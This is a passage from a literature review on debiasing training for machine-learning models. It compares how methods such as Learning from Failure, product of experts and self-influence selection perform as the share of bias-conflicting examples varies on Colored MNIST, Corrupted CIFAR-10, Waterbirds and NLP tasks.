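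It is often unclear whether this condition holds, because a dataset from another source can contain the same cues. In Mikula and colleagues' experiments, confidence regularisation targeting one cue, the distance between question words and the answer, raised average F1 on three out-of-domain sets by 2.8 points, but the model's reliance on that cue also increased by 1.1 points. A gain on out-of-domain data therefore does not prove that a model has stopped using the cue.

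In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD by how little they relied on five known cues, then compared this ranking with the models' rankings by score on other datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the agreement was 0.75 for NewsQA but 0.09 for NQ. It was 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation set, so an in-domain test can be a better guide to reliance on these cues than an out-of-domain one. They did not examine any of the six test sets that Wu and colleagues use.

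They also trained RoBERTa-large on different datasets and measured how far its accuracy on SQuAD questions fell when the cues did not apply. The average relative drop was 3.1% after training on NewsQA, 3.2% after training on either SQuAD or NQ, and 15.3% after training on TriviaQA. By Wu and colleagues' "all four" share, NQ is 23 times as biased as NewsQA, but the models trained on them relied on these cues about equally. This doesn't contradict the large gain on NQ, because Wu and colleagues' experiments used different cues and a different model. But it suggests that the share of examples that bias models can answer poorly predicts how much a trained model will use a particular cue.

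### Later use of the method

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison across all five training sets. In the closest, *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, Wang and Lee (2026) reused Wu and colleagues' bias weights with confidence regularisation to train ELECTRA-small on SQuAD alone. Exact match rose by 0.9 points on SQuAD's development set, 0.7 on AddSent and 0.6 on AddOneSent. The last two are adversarial sets that insert a misleading sentence into each passage.

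These gains are close to the 0.76-point out-of-domain gain that Wu and colleagues found for SQuAD, though the model and tests are different. Training on all five datasets together raised the gains to between 1.8 and 2.2 points. Wang and Lee did not train on the other four datasets separately or report distillation without the bias weights, so their results do not establish the order of the middle three datasets or how much the teacher contributed.

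They also examined 100 of the original model's errors on the adversarial sets and attributed 61 to matching words between the question and the passage. The debiased model corrected only 4 of those 61.

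## Experiments that vary the amount of bias and keep the task fixed

On image datasets where researchers add the cue themselves, debiasing training usually helps most when only a few percent of the training examples conflict with the cue. The benefit shrinks as conflicting examples become more common, and several methods make results much worse well before the bias is gone. On one of the two most-used datasets, the benefit also shrinks when almost no examples conflict with the cue.

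These experiments are stronger evidence than comparisons between datasets because little else changes. SNLI and LCQMC differ in language, number of labels, text length and test set, and any of these could explain a difference in gain. When researchers recolour the same handwritten digits, the task, the test set and the number of training images stay the same. However, strengthening the colour cue necessarily reduces the number of images that conflict with it. In a set of 55,000 images, 11,000 conflict with the cue at a rate of 20%, but only 275 do at 0.5%.

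### Four versions of the same data

Kuang and colleagues built four versions of Colored MNIST that differ in how many of the ten colours are associated with a particular digit and how reliable that association is. The last column gives the bias magnitude of an associated colour, calculated from their settings.

| Version | Colours tied to a digit | Share of a tied colour's images that show its digit | Bias magnitude |
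|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Weak, all colours | 10 | 50% | 0.37 |
| Strong, one colour | 1 | 98% | 3.20 |
| Strong, all colours | 10 | 98% | 3.20 |

They call the second version "low magnitude, low prevalence". Its bias is weak, but its prevalence is 1, because every image has a tied colour and the magnitude of 0.37 is well above the threshold of 0.1 that they use for COCO.

In the third version, the nine colours that are supposed to be neutral are each a cue against the tied digit, with a magnitude of 0.29. If all colours are equally common, 98% of the tied digit's images have the tied colour, so the digit makes up about 0.2% of the images in the other nine colours instead of 10%.

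On each version, Kuang and colleagues compared plain training with Learning from Failure (LfF), which gives extra weight to examples on which a bias model does badly. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the cue is a type of image corruption. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Plain, conflicting | LfF, conflicting | Plain, overall | LfF, overall |
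|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colored MNIST** | | | | |
| Unbiased | – | – | 94.1% | 70.2% |
| Weak, all colours | 91.1% | 68.4% | 91.7% | 69.7% |
| Strong, one colour | 85.2% | 58.0% | 89.8% | 63.3% |
| Strong, all colours | 48.5% | 65.6% | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| **Corrupted CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Unbiased | – | – | 67.9% | 52.0% |
| Weak, all corruptions | 62.5% | 55.0% | 64.3% | 55.4% |
| Strong, one corruption | 55.9% | 47.7% | 65.1% | 54.1% |
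| Strong, all corruptions | 29.4% | 35.3% | 35.4% | 39.0% |

LfF helped only when the bias was both strong and widespread. When the bias was weaker or less widespread, LfF lowered accuracy even on conflicting examples, the ones it is meant to emphasise. With one strong colour, accuracy on these examples fell by 27 points.

On Colored MNIST, LfF's accuracy varied little, from 63% to 70% overall, while the accuracy of plain training ranged from 53% to 94%. LfF's gain over plain training therefore changed sign mainly because plain training became less accurate as bias increased. LfF itself lowers accuracy substantially on this dataset at every level of bias, so it helps only when the cue lowers accuracy more.

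The version with one strong colour is harder for plain training than its low prevalence suggests. Plain training was right on 90.3% of the supposedly neutral test images, compared with 94.1% of all test images after training on unbiased data. This could be because one digit almost never appears in nine colours during training. If accuracy on the other nine digits were still 94.1%, accuracy on that digit would have to be about 56% to bring the average down to 90.3%.

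Kuang and colleagues also tested three related methods. One recombines features of different images. The other two add BiasEnsemble, which uses several bias models to filter out examples that likely conflict with the bias before training the final bias model. All three methods were less accurate overall than plain training when the data was unbiased or had either of the lighter forms of bias, but more accurate when the bias was strong and widespread.

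However, the size of the loss varied a lot. On unbiased Colored MNIST, LfF lost 24 points by itself but 10 with BiasEnsemble. Its gain under strong, widespread bias was also slightly larger with BiasEnsemble (14 points instead of 11), so a method that loses less on unbiased data doesn't necessarily gain less on biased data.

To test settings between these versions, Kuang and colleagues raised the reliability of the tied colours in steps. LfF's accuracy first rose, then fell when the bias became extreme. When they increased the number of tied colours instead, its accuracy generally kept rising. LfF's gain over plain training can keep growing even after its accuracy starts to fall, because plain training also gets worse as the bias grows.

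LfF might lose less on lightly biased data with other settings. These experiments used the default settings from the original papers, which had mostly tested heavily biased data.

### Destroying the features of the task

To keep the bias model from learning the task, Kuang and colleagues shuffle the patches of the images it sees, a method they call Debias in Destruction. On the three less biased versions of Colored MNIST, the method recovered 96% to 97% of the accuracy that LfF had lost relative to plain training. On unbiased data, for instance, it raised accuracy from 70.2% to 93.2%, compared with 94.1% for plain training. It also raised accuracy under strong, widespread bias, from 64.6% to 68.0%.

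It worked less well on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where it recovered just over 80% of the loss under the two lighter forms of bias but only a third on unbiased data (from 52.0% to 57.3%, compared with 67.9% for plain training). Kuang and colleagues explain that shuffling destroys a digit's only feature, its shape, but leaves an object's texture and colour. The bias model can therefore still learn part of the task.

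Under light or no bias, the repaired LfF never had higher overall accuracy than plain training on these two datasets. The repair mostly removed the harm. With one strong colour, the repaired LfF was more accurate than plain training on conflicting examples (90.5% compared with 85.2%) but less accurate on aligned examples (83.0% compared with 99.3%). The model seems to have overcorrected by treating the colour as evidence against the digit it was paired with. The drop on aligned examples hardly affects the overall score because they make up only about 1% of the balanced test set.

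How the image is destroyed also matters a great deal. Kuang and colleagues tried nine variants on the version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with one strong cue, where LfF alone scored 54.2%. Shuffling patches of 8 by 8 pixels raised this to 63.1%. Shuffling patches of 2, 4 or 16 pixels, shuffling single pixels, and blanking out the centre of the image all gave between 50.9% and 55.8%. Eight of the nine variants helped little or not at all, and without a balanced test set it would be hard to identify the one that worked.

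The repair also requires researchers to identify the features that define the task and find a way to destroy them without destroying the cue, though they don't have to identify the cue itself. For example, shuffling the words of a sentence preserves cues such as the word "not" and the word overlap between two sentences, but it destroys cues that depend on word order, such as the hypothesis appearing word for word in the premise.

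### Four image datasets with up to 20% conflicting examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) independently compare more methods on more datasets in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*. They point out that earlier debiasing studies had tested at most 5% conflicting examples, and they add a setting with 20%. Besides Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, they use BFFHQ and BAR. BFFHQ is a set of face photos in which the task is to tell young people from old, and most of the young people are women. In BAR, actions are correlated with places.

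The researchers compared plain training with eight debiasing methods and averaged five runs of each. The table shows the overall gain of two methods, LfF and EnD. LfF has to find the conflicting examples by itself. EnD is given the cue of every training image and discourages the network from representing images alike just because they share a cue.

| Training data | Method | 0.5% conflicting | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
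|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | LfF | +27.4 | +26.3 | +15.8 | +4.9 | −2.0 |
| Colored MNIST | EnD | +2.1 | +8.0 | +3.9 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| BFFHQ | LfF | −0.4 | −4.7 | −4.3 | −10.9 | −11.9 |
| BFFHQ | EnD | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Waterbirds | LfF | −4.4 | −2.6 | −2.8 | −7.4 | −6.3 |
| Waterbirds | EnD | +1.3 | +4.1 | +8.2 | +1.6 | +0.3 |

EnD gained less than LfF on heavily biased digits, but at 20% it was always within a point of plain training, while LfF lost up to 12 points. The other two methods that need no information about the cue also had lower overall accuracy than plain training at 20% on these three datasets. On Colored MNIST, plain training was more accurate than all eight methods. On BAR, however, LfF gained 0.6 points at 20%.

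LfF sometimes improved accuracy on conflicting examples but reduced it more on aligned ones, which overall accuracy does not show. On conflicting examples, LfF gained 3 to 4 points on BFFHQ when up to 2% of the training data conflicted, and 19 to 28 points on Waterbirds. When 5% or 20% of BFFHQ's training data conflicted, LfF lost about 11 points on the conflicting examples too, so plain training would have been better even for a user who cared only about those examples.

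Lee and colleagues argue that the data at 20% were still biased enough to need correction, because plain training still did better on aligned examples than on conflicting ones. The gap ranged from 5 points on BFFHQ to 20 points on Waterbirds, compared with 49 and 54 points at 0.5%.

But the same 20% corresponds to a bias magnitude of 0.22 in BFFHQ and Waterbirds, which have two classes, but 1.15 in Colored MNIST, which has ten.

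Lee and colleagues also found that making the bias model smaller is a simpler way to keep it from learning the task. On BFFHQ with 1% conflicting examples, they replaced LfF's bias model, an 18-layer image network called ResNet18, with a three-layer network. LfF's overall accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.5%, which turned a loss of 4.7 points into a gain of 2.4. The small network detected the cue better. Its accuracy was 39 points higher on aligned validation examples than on conflicting ones, compared with 25 points higher for ResNet18. Lee and colleagues did not test this change on lightly biased data, where LfF's losses were greatest.

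### From 0.5% to 90% conflicting examples

Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) report the most complete curve in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*. They trained ResNet18 on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with nine different proportions of bias-conflicting samples, up to 90%, the proportion at which a ten-class dataset is unbiased.

Their own method starts from the observation that conflicting examples resemble labelling errors, since both contradict what the model has learned from the majority. It ranks training examples by self-influence, an estimate of how much the loss on an example would rise if that example were left out of training:

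self-influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. A typical example has a low value because the model could learn to get it right from the other examples. To keep the features of the task out of this estimate, Jung and colleagues calculate it after only five passes through the data, using a loss that favours easy examples.

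They then select the 100 examples with the highest values in each class. They repeat this with three random initialisations and keep only the examples selected in all three runs. Finally, they train an existing model for another 100 steps on this set, together with a random sample of the remaining examples at a tenth of the weight.

The table gives the accuracy of plain training and the gain from each of three methods. SelecMix, which here builds on LfF, blends pairs of images to create examples that contradict the cue. The self-influence method here starts from a plainly trained model.

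| | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 20.5% | 24.9% | 29.0% | 40.2% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 76.0% |
| LfF | +4.8 | +6.2 | +9.7 | +5.9 | +0.3 | −5.1 | −11.0 | −12.4 | −12.6 |
| SelecMix | +17.1 | +15.2 | +18.6 | +14.6 | +2.6 | −3.5 | −8.8 | −8.7 | −10.2 |
| Self-influence | +6.1 | +8.6 | +11.8 | +9.1 | +3.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −2.5 |

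All three methods gained most at 2%, and at 30% they gained almost nothing or made results worse. The gain was larger at 2% than at 0.5%, by many times the standard errors for the self-influence method, but the difference for SelecMix is too small to be sure of.

The bias was still lowering scores when the gains disappeared. When 30% of the training examples conflicted with the bias, plain training scored about 10 points lower than on unbiased data, so a good debiasing method could have gained up to about 10 points. LfF instead scored 5 points lower than plain training. Small gains are usually explained by a lightly biased dataset leaving little to correct, which fits the results at 70% and 90% but not the result at 30%.

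The self-influence method lost much less, and the likely reason for its remaining loss is the size of the selected set. At 50% conflicting, about 22,500 of the 45,000 training images contradict the cue, but only about 145 passed the selection. The final training steps therefore concentrated on a tiny part of the data. When Jung and colleagues selected 2,000 examples per class instead of 100, the results improved at every level they tested:

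| Selected per class | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| 2,000 | +5.6 | +3.1 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

With the larger set, the method recovered 54% of the gap to unbiased data when 30% of examples conflicted with the bias, and 67% when half did. The extra training steps alone are unlikely to explain these gains, because the same procedure gained almost nothing on unbiased data. In this experiment, the gain shrank towards zero as the bias disappeared but did not become a loss.

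The larger set would not suit heavily biased data. When only 0.5% of the images are conflicting, there are about 225 of them, so a selection of thousands would be almost entirely aligned images. Jung and colleagues found that selecting more examples slightly lowered accuracy at 0.5% and raised it at 5%. They acknowledge that choosing the right number requires information about how biased the data are.

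Not every method peaks at 2%. BPA, which groups similar examples into clusters and reweights the clusters, gained 5.0 points at 0.5% but lost 6.0 points at 5%. Group DRO, which is given the cue, gained more at 5% (17.1 points) than at 0.5% (12.9 points). Jung and colleagues did not run either method on less biased data, so it is unclear where Group DRO's gain would begin to fall.

### When conflicting examples become very rare

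Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, looked more closely at heavily biased training data. The table shows gains on one of their two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, measured at the best epoch (pass through the training data) of each run. Their own method, gradient alignment, estimates which examples conflict with the cue and balances the contributions of these examples and the rest throughout training. They used the same estimates for product of experts.

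| Method | 0.5% conflicting | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | +16.7 | +20.5 | +20.0 | +14.7 |
| Gradient alignment | +17.1 | +20.2 | +21.3 | +16.1 |
| Product of experts | +24.8 | +23.2 | +18.3 | +9.5 |

LfF and gradient alignment again gained most over plain training with 1% or 2% conflicting examples. When the share of conflicting examples dropped from 1% to 0.5%, plain training's accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, to 17.9%, because it was already close to the 10% expected from guessing. LfF's accuracy fell by 8.3 points, so its gain over plain training shrank.

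LfF's gain has no such peak on Colored MNIST within the tested range. In the experiments of both Zhao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, the gain was still rising as the share of conflicting examples fell to 0.5%. A plausible reason is that digits are easier to learn from a few hundred examples than photographs of animals and vehicles are. The gain should disappear here too when there are no conflicting examples, so it must start to decline somewhere below 0.5%.

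The gain from product of experts kept growing up to the most biased setting on both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10. On the second version, its accuracy rose from 36.8% to 42.4% when the share of conflicting examples fell from 1% to 0.5%. It is unclear why a model would do better with fewer examples that contradict the cue, so the rise may be a peculiarity of the settings. On Colored MNIST with 5% conflicting examples, product of experts lost 5.5 points.

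If scarce data limit the gain, another source of information about the task should help most when conflicting examples are rarest. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this by adding a second training task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. This task needs no labels and lets the network learn about the objects from aligned images too. On the version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 shown in the table, it raised the final accuracy of gradient alignment by 3.9 points when 5% of the training examples were conflicting and by 10.2 points when 0.5% were.

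The nearest equivalent for text is He and colleagues' experiment with a planted word in SNLI. Plain training lost almost no accuracy when the word indicated the wrong label in at least 27% of the training examples, and no method beat chance when the word always indicated the right one. Debiasing can therefore help substantially only between these extremes, as with images. The curve may still differ, because this experiment used a pretrained model and a single planted word, while the image networks learned from scratch.

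### Where the gain turns into a loss

No particular share of conflicting examples marks the point at which debiasing becomes harmful. The four studies all ran LfF on Colored MNIST, with very different results:

| Study | 0.5% conflicting | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | +27.4 | +26.3 | +15.8 | +4.9 | −2.0 | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, best epoch | +27.8 | +19.6 | +13.1 | +2.5 | – | – | – |
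| Zhao and colleagues, last epoch | +24.6 | +9.3 | +1.6 | −7.3 | – | – | – |
| Jung and colleagues | +17.3 | +3.0 | −8.1 | −2.0 | – | – | – |
| Kuang and colleagues | – | – | +11.2 | – | – | −22.0 | −24.0 |

When 2% of the training examples conflicted with the bias, LfF gained 16 points in one study and lost 8 in another on the same kind of data. Part of the reason is that plain training already scored 93.9% at this level in Jung and colleagues' experiments, compared with between 53% and 74% in the other three studies, so LfF had far less to correct. Jung and colleagues used ResNet18, whereas the other studies used small fully connected networks.

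The benefit also depends on when training stops. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with 5% of training examples conflicting with the bias, LfF's accuracy fell by 10 points between its best and last epochs, while plain training's fell by less than half a point. LfF therefore scored 7.3 points below plain training when both were measured at their last epoch, but 2.5 points above it when both were measured at their best. Zhao and colleagues warn that results from the best epoch are too optimistic, because finding that epoch requires unbiased data that users normally don't have. Gradient alignment beat plain training by about 6.5 points at both the best and the last epoch.

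Lee and colleagues chose epochs and settings using a validation set with the conflicting examples marked. When they used ordinary validation accuracy instead, the average score of plain training and the eight debiasing methods on Colored MNIST fell from 41.3% to 32.0% at 0.5% conflicting, but hardly changed at 20%. Published gains on heavily biased data may therefore depend on information about the cue, even when the method doesn't use any.

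Much of the remaining variation depends on how accurate a method is on unbiased data. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of SoftCon, a method tailored to a known type of cue, stayed between 77.7% and 78.0% at all five levels of bias that Lee and colleagues tested. Plain training improved from 64.2% to 79.2% as the bias decreased, so SoftCon's gain fell from 13.8 points to −1.3. Any method that is less accurate than plain training on unbiased data must fall behind at some level of bias, and a method with a larger deficit will tend to fall behind while the data are still more heavily biased. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF was 12.6 points behind on unbiased data, and its gain was almost zero when 20% of the examples conflicted with the bias. The self-influence method with 100 examples per class was 2.5 points behind on unbiased data and matched plain training at about 30% conflicting examples. With 2,000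 per class, it was not behind plain training at any level tested.

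## How the type of cue and the model change the gain

The effect of debiasing training can differ greatly between two datasets with the same share of biased examples. Cues differ in how easily a model learns them, which examples contain them and what other cues accompany them, so a model may ignore a cue in one dataset and depend on it in another. Pretraining also changes the effect, because it makes some features easier to learn than others.

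### Measuring how easily a model learns a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measure ease of learning by the **minimum description length** (MDL). This is the number of bits needed to send someone the labels of a dataset when that person already has the inputs. To estimate it, they train a classifier on a small first block of the data, use it to predict the next block, add that block to the training data, and repeat:

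MDL = sum over all examples of −log₂(probability given to the right label)

A label predicted with 99% confidence takes about 0.014 bits to encode, and one predicted with 50% confidence takes 1 bit. If the classifier learns a feature after a few examples, most of the later labels take almost no bits to encode, so the MDL is low.

Lovering and colleagues divide the MDL of the cue by the MDL of the real feature, each measured separately. A ratio above 1 means the real feature is easier to learn than the cue.

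### How many conflicting examples a model needs

In the simplest experiment, a small network classifies sequences of ten numbers. The cue is always the number 2, which takes about 0.4 kilobits to learn. The real feature takes 0.3 kilobits when it is the presence of the number 1, and 398 kilobits when it is the first and last numbers being equal. The second figure is higher than the 200 kilobits that guessing would take because classifiers trained on the small early blocks were often confidently wrong.

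All training sets contained 200,000 sequences. With the easy feature, the network made no errors on conflicting examples once 0.1% of the training data, or 200 sequences, conflicted with the cue. With the hard feature, it kept following the cue even when much of the training data conflicted with it.

The real feature was always right in these data, so a model that knew both features perfectly would have followed the real one after a single conflicting example. Models needed more examples because the real feature was hard to learn.

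Lovering and colleagues then trained language models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs, each with a real feature and a cue. In one pair, the real feature is whether a word like "ever" has a negation in the right place, and the cue is whether the sentence contains a negation at all. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also has a negation but is ungrammatical, so it conflicts with the cue.

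The experiments started with 2,000 sentences and tested seven rates of conflicting examples, from 0% to 50%. The result for each pair of real feature and cue was the lowest rate at which the model's F-score, a measure of accuracy, exceeded 0.99. The rank correlation between this rate and the MDL ratio was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Models needed fewer conflicting examples when the real feature was easier relative to the cue, and some needed none when it was the easier of the two.

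Because the remaining sentences were split evenly between grammatical sentences with the cue and ungrammatical ones without it, a rate of 5% corresponds to a biased degree of 0.90, 10% to 0.82 and 20% to 0.67. A cue with a biased degree of 0.9 can thus be harmless if the real feature is easy to learn, but even 0.7 can mislead the model if the feature is hard. Lovering and colleagues caution that their correlations don't prove that ease of learning causes the difference.

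### An apparently opposite result for question answering

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They selected questions for which only one cue worked and measured how many bits BERT needed to learn the answers. They then varied the share of conflicting questions in training until BERT scored equally well on aligned and conflicting questions.

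| Cue | Dataset | MDL (kilobits) | Conflicting share at equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is in the first sentence | SQuAD | 4.65 | 70% |
| Answer is in the most similar sentence | SQuAD | 4.94 | scores almost never equal |
| Only one name has the right type | SQuAD | 5.75 | scores almost never equal |
| Option contains a particular word | RACE | 0.52 | 80% |
| Option shares the most words with the text | RACE | 4.16 | 90% |

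Shinoda and colleagues found that the easier cue needed fewer conflicting examples, whereas Lovering and colleagues found that an easier cue needs more. The results probably differ because Lovering and colleagues looked for almost perfect accuracy, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on two sets of questions.

Equal scores on questions that fit a cue and questions that don't may not mean that a model has stopped using the cue. Even for a careful reader, a question may be easier when its answer is in the sentence most similar to it. A model that ignored similarity would then still do better on those questions, and its scores would become equal only if it learned to avoid the most similar sentence.

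The shares in the table are also close to those expected without bias. RACE questions have four options, so an uninformative rule for picking one is wrong 75% of the time. If a SQuAD passage has five sentences and the answer is equally likely to be in any of them, 80% of answers are outside the first. BERT reached equal scores roughly where the cues stopped being informative. It may have reached that point sooner with easy cues because a model that easily detects a cue can also easily learn that the cue has become unreliable.

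Shinoda and colleagues made a more useful comparison, between cues within a dataset. They trained models on questions for which every cue worked, then tested them on questions for which only one cue worked. In extractive question answering, BERT and RoBERTa both relied most on the answer being in the first sentence. None of the four bias models that Wu and colleagues used targets this cue directly, so their method may not have fully removed the reliance on it.

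On the multiple-choice datasets, the models learned to use word overlap early in training but ended up relying more on a particular word associated with the right option. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a model needs hundreds of steps to learn this association, whereas pretrained models may already be able to detect overlap. A debiasing method that assumes the cue is whatever a model learns first would therefore target overlap and could miss the word.

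### Why the number of examples matters as well as the share

The amount of data also changes which feature a model prefers, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026). The paper treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A simple cue takes few bits to describe but leaves some labels unexplained. A complex feature takes more bits but saves bits on every example, so it becomes the better choice once the dataset is large enough.

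Suppose the real feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue and predicts every label correctly, while the cue is wrong on 10% of the examples. Encoding the labels then takes 0.47 bits per example with the cue and none with the real feature. The real feature gives the shorter total description once there are about 21,000 examples, of which 2,100 conflict with the cue. If the cue is wrong on only 1% of the examples, this takes about 124,000 examples, of which 1,240 conflict.

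In this calculation, the favoured feature can change with the size of the dataset, even if the share of conflicting examples stays the same. Real networks are not perfect compressors, but the paper reports that its framework accurately predicted how models behaved outside their training distribution on partly synthetic datasets.

### A few examples can cause most of the reliance

The same number of biased examples can also have very different effects within one dataset. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through the centre of 100 training images from one class of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They then drew the same line on test images from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

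The network hardly relied on the line when it was on the 100 images whose objects were easiest to recognise, but relied on it heavily when it was on the 100 hardest images. The share of biased examples was 0.2% in both cases. Between these two extremes, reliance rose faster than the difficulty of the images.

This is probably because a cue lowers the loss only on examples where the real feature leaves it high. If the network already recognises a frog with near certainty, the line adds almost nothing, but on a blurred or unusual frog, the line may be the easiest way to get the label right. A method that down-weights all examples with the same cue equally therefore applies much of its correction to examples that contribute little to the bias.

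A small share of biased examples can also do harm when the cue occurs naturally. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to classify gender in CelebA photos. In the training data, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, so fewer than 10% of all images had the cue. The network was still considerably less accurate on women with glasses than one trained on photos without glasses.

Many debiasing methods look for examples that a network learns unusually early or late, which works when the cue dominates the data. But in Mulchandani and Kim's experiment, early accuracy did not separate the men with glasses from the others, even when half of the men wore them. So if a method brings no gain on lightly biased data, it may be because the method cannot find the biased examples, not because the cue is harmless.

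Mulchandani and Kim instead remove a small part of the training data that contains the most influential examples. Deletion is safer here than in the earlier case of the word "no", because the training data contain no women with glasses who could turn the cue into evidence for the opposite label. Mulchandani and Kim also report state-of-the-art results with this method on the usual benchmarks. However, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing data-pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers.

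### Separating a hard example from a missing cue

Finding the influential examples requires knowing how hard the real feature is to recognise. Mulchandani and Kim could measure this directly in CIFAR-10 because they trained a network before adding the line, but most datasets already contain the cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows that removing the backgrounds from Waterbirds considerably changes a common difficulty score based on a network's early error. An ordinary waterbird on land can appear harder to recognise than an unusual one on water.

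Their explanation combines the strength of a cue with the amount of bias. Consider a task with two labels in which every example is either aligned or conflicting. Let α be the share of aligned examples, and let βs and βc be the strengths of the cue and the real feature. For an idealised, very wide network, they prove that the cue dominates early training if

βs × (2α − 1) > βc

The factor 2α − 1 is the aligned share minus the conflicting share. Each aligned example pushes the network towards the cue, and each conflicting example pushes it away. The real feature predicts the correct label in every example, so no example pushes the network away from it.

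The cue has to be 1.1 times as strong as the real feature to dominate when 95% of the examples are aligned, 1.7 times as strong at 80%, and 5 times as strong at 60%. A very easy cue in a lightly biased dataset can therefore have the same early effect as a moderately easy cue in a heavily biased one. This result covers only the start of training, so it does not show which feature the network will use in the end.

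Fazla and Hashemi estimate the two kinds of difficulty with two networks. They steer the first towards the cue by giving extra weight to the examples with the lowest loss, then train the second with the product-of-experts formula. For each example, they add up each network's losses during training to get one difficulty score for the cue and another for the real feature.

Fazla and Hashemi use the two networks only to select training examples, then train a new model on those examples in the ordinary way. With 10% of Waterbirds, or about 480 images, this raised worst-group accuracy by 11.3% over plain training. Methods that discard 90% of the data do not usually improve on plain training, and the result suggests that which examples conflict matters as well as how many do.

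### When debiasing shifts reliance to another cue

Removing one cue helps only if the model then learns the task. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by planting two cues in six tasks. The debiasing methods targeted one cue, a particular word or number, but had no information about the other, an overlap between the two inputs.

Three tasks use pairs of number sequences. The model has to compare the first numbers, compare the sums of the first five numbers, or decide whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use sentences and require knowledge of synonyms, logic or common sense.

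The table shows how often BERT's answer matched the label suggested by the hidden cue. A value of 0.5 means the cue had no influence, and 1 means it determined every answer.

| Task | Plain | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Divisibility | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
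| Synonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Logic | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Common sense | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation increased it in three tasks and reduced it in the other three, although Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increases it.

All three methods greatly reduced reliance on the targeted cue, so a test for that cue alone would have shown success even where the model had merely replaced one shortcut with another. This problem probably isn't limited to planted cues, since Mikula and colleagues saw a similar shift among natural cues in SQuAD.

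The shift was most complete on the hardest tasks. BERT never learned the divisibility or common-sense task, scoring about 50% on unbiased tests with every method, so the hidden cue was the only useful cue left once it could no longer use the targeted one.

Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the hidden cue. The table gives the gain in percentage points on test data with no planted cue.

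| Task | Plain accuracy | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 86.7% | +8.8 | +8.5 | −7.1 |
| Sum | 85.3% | −2.2 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| Divisibility | 50.1% | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Synonyms | 72.1% | −3.7 | −1.4 | −6.3 |
| Logic | 99.9% | −9.9 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Common sense | 50.3% | +1.3 | +2.4 | −0.3 |

Reweighting and product of experts removed nearly all reliance on the planted cue in every task, but produced a clear gain in only one. These tests have no conflicting examples, so they measure how well the model performs the task rather than how well it avoids relying on the cue. Gains on conflicting examples could be much larger. Still, the results show that removing reliance on a cue is not enough for a model to learn the task.

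They also show that MDL measured on a few hundred examples can make a task look impossible to learn, even if it becomes easy with more data. Ravichander and colleagues measured MDL on 476 examples for each of the three language tasks, where guessing would give 476 bits. The logic task's MDL was 477 bits, no better than guessing, yet BERT scored 99.9% on it after training on 20,000 examples.

In further tests on the synonym task, product of experts and reweighting worked better with larger datasets. Deleting biased examples worked worst when those examples were common, because too few examples remained for training. When Ravichander and colleagues added labelling errors, models trained without debiasing relied more on the targeted cue, while models trained with reweighting, product of experts or deletion relied more on the hidden one.

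Debiasing can also leave the targeted cue in a model's internal representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained simple classifiers to detect cues from these representations and found that the cues were easier to detect after debiasing. But a model doesn't necessarily use everything that such a classifier can detect, so debiasing could still improve its answers.

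### Seven cues at once

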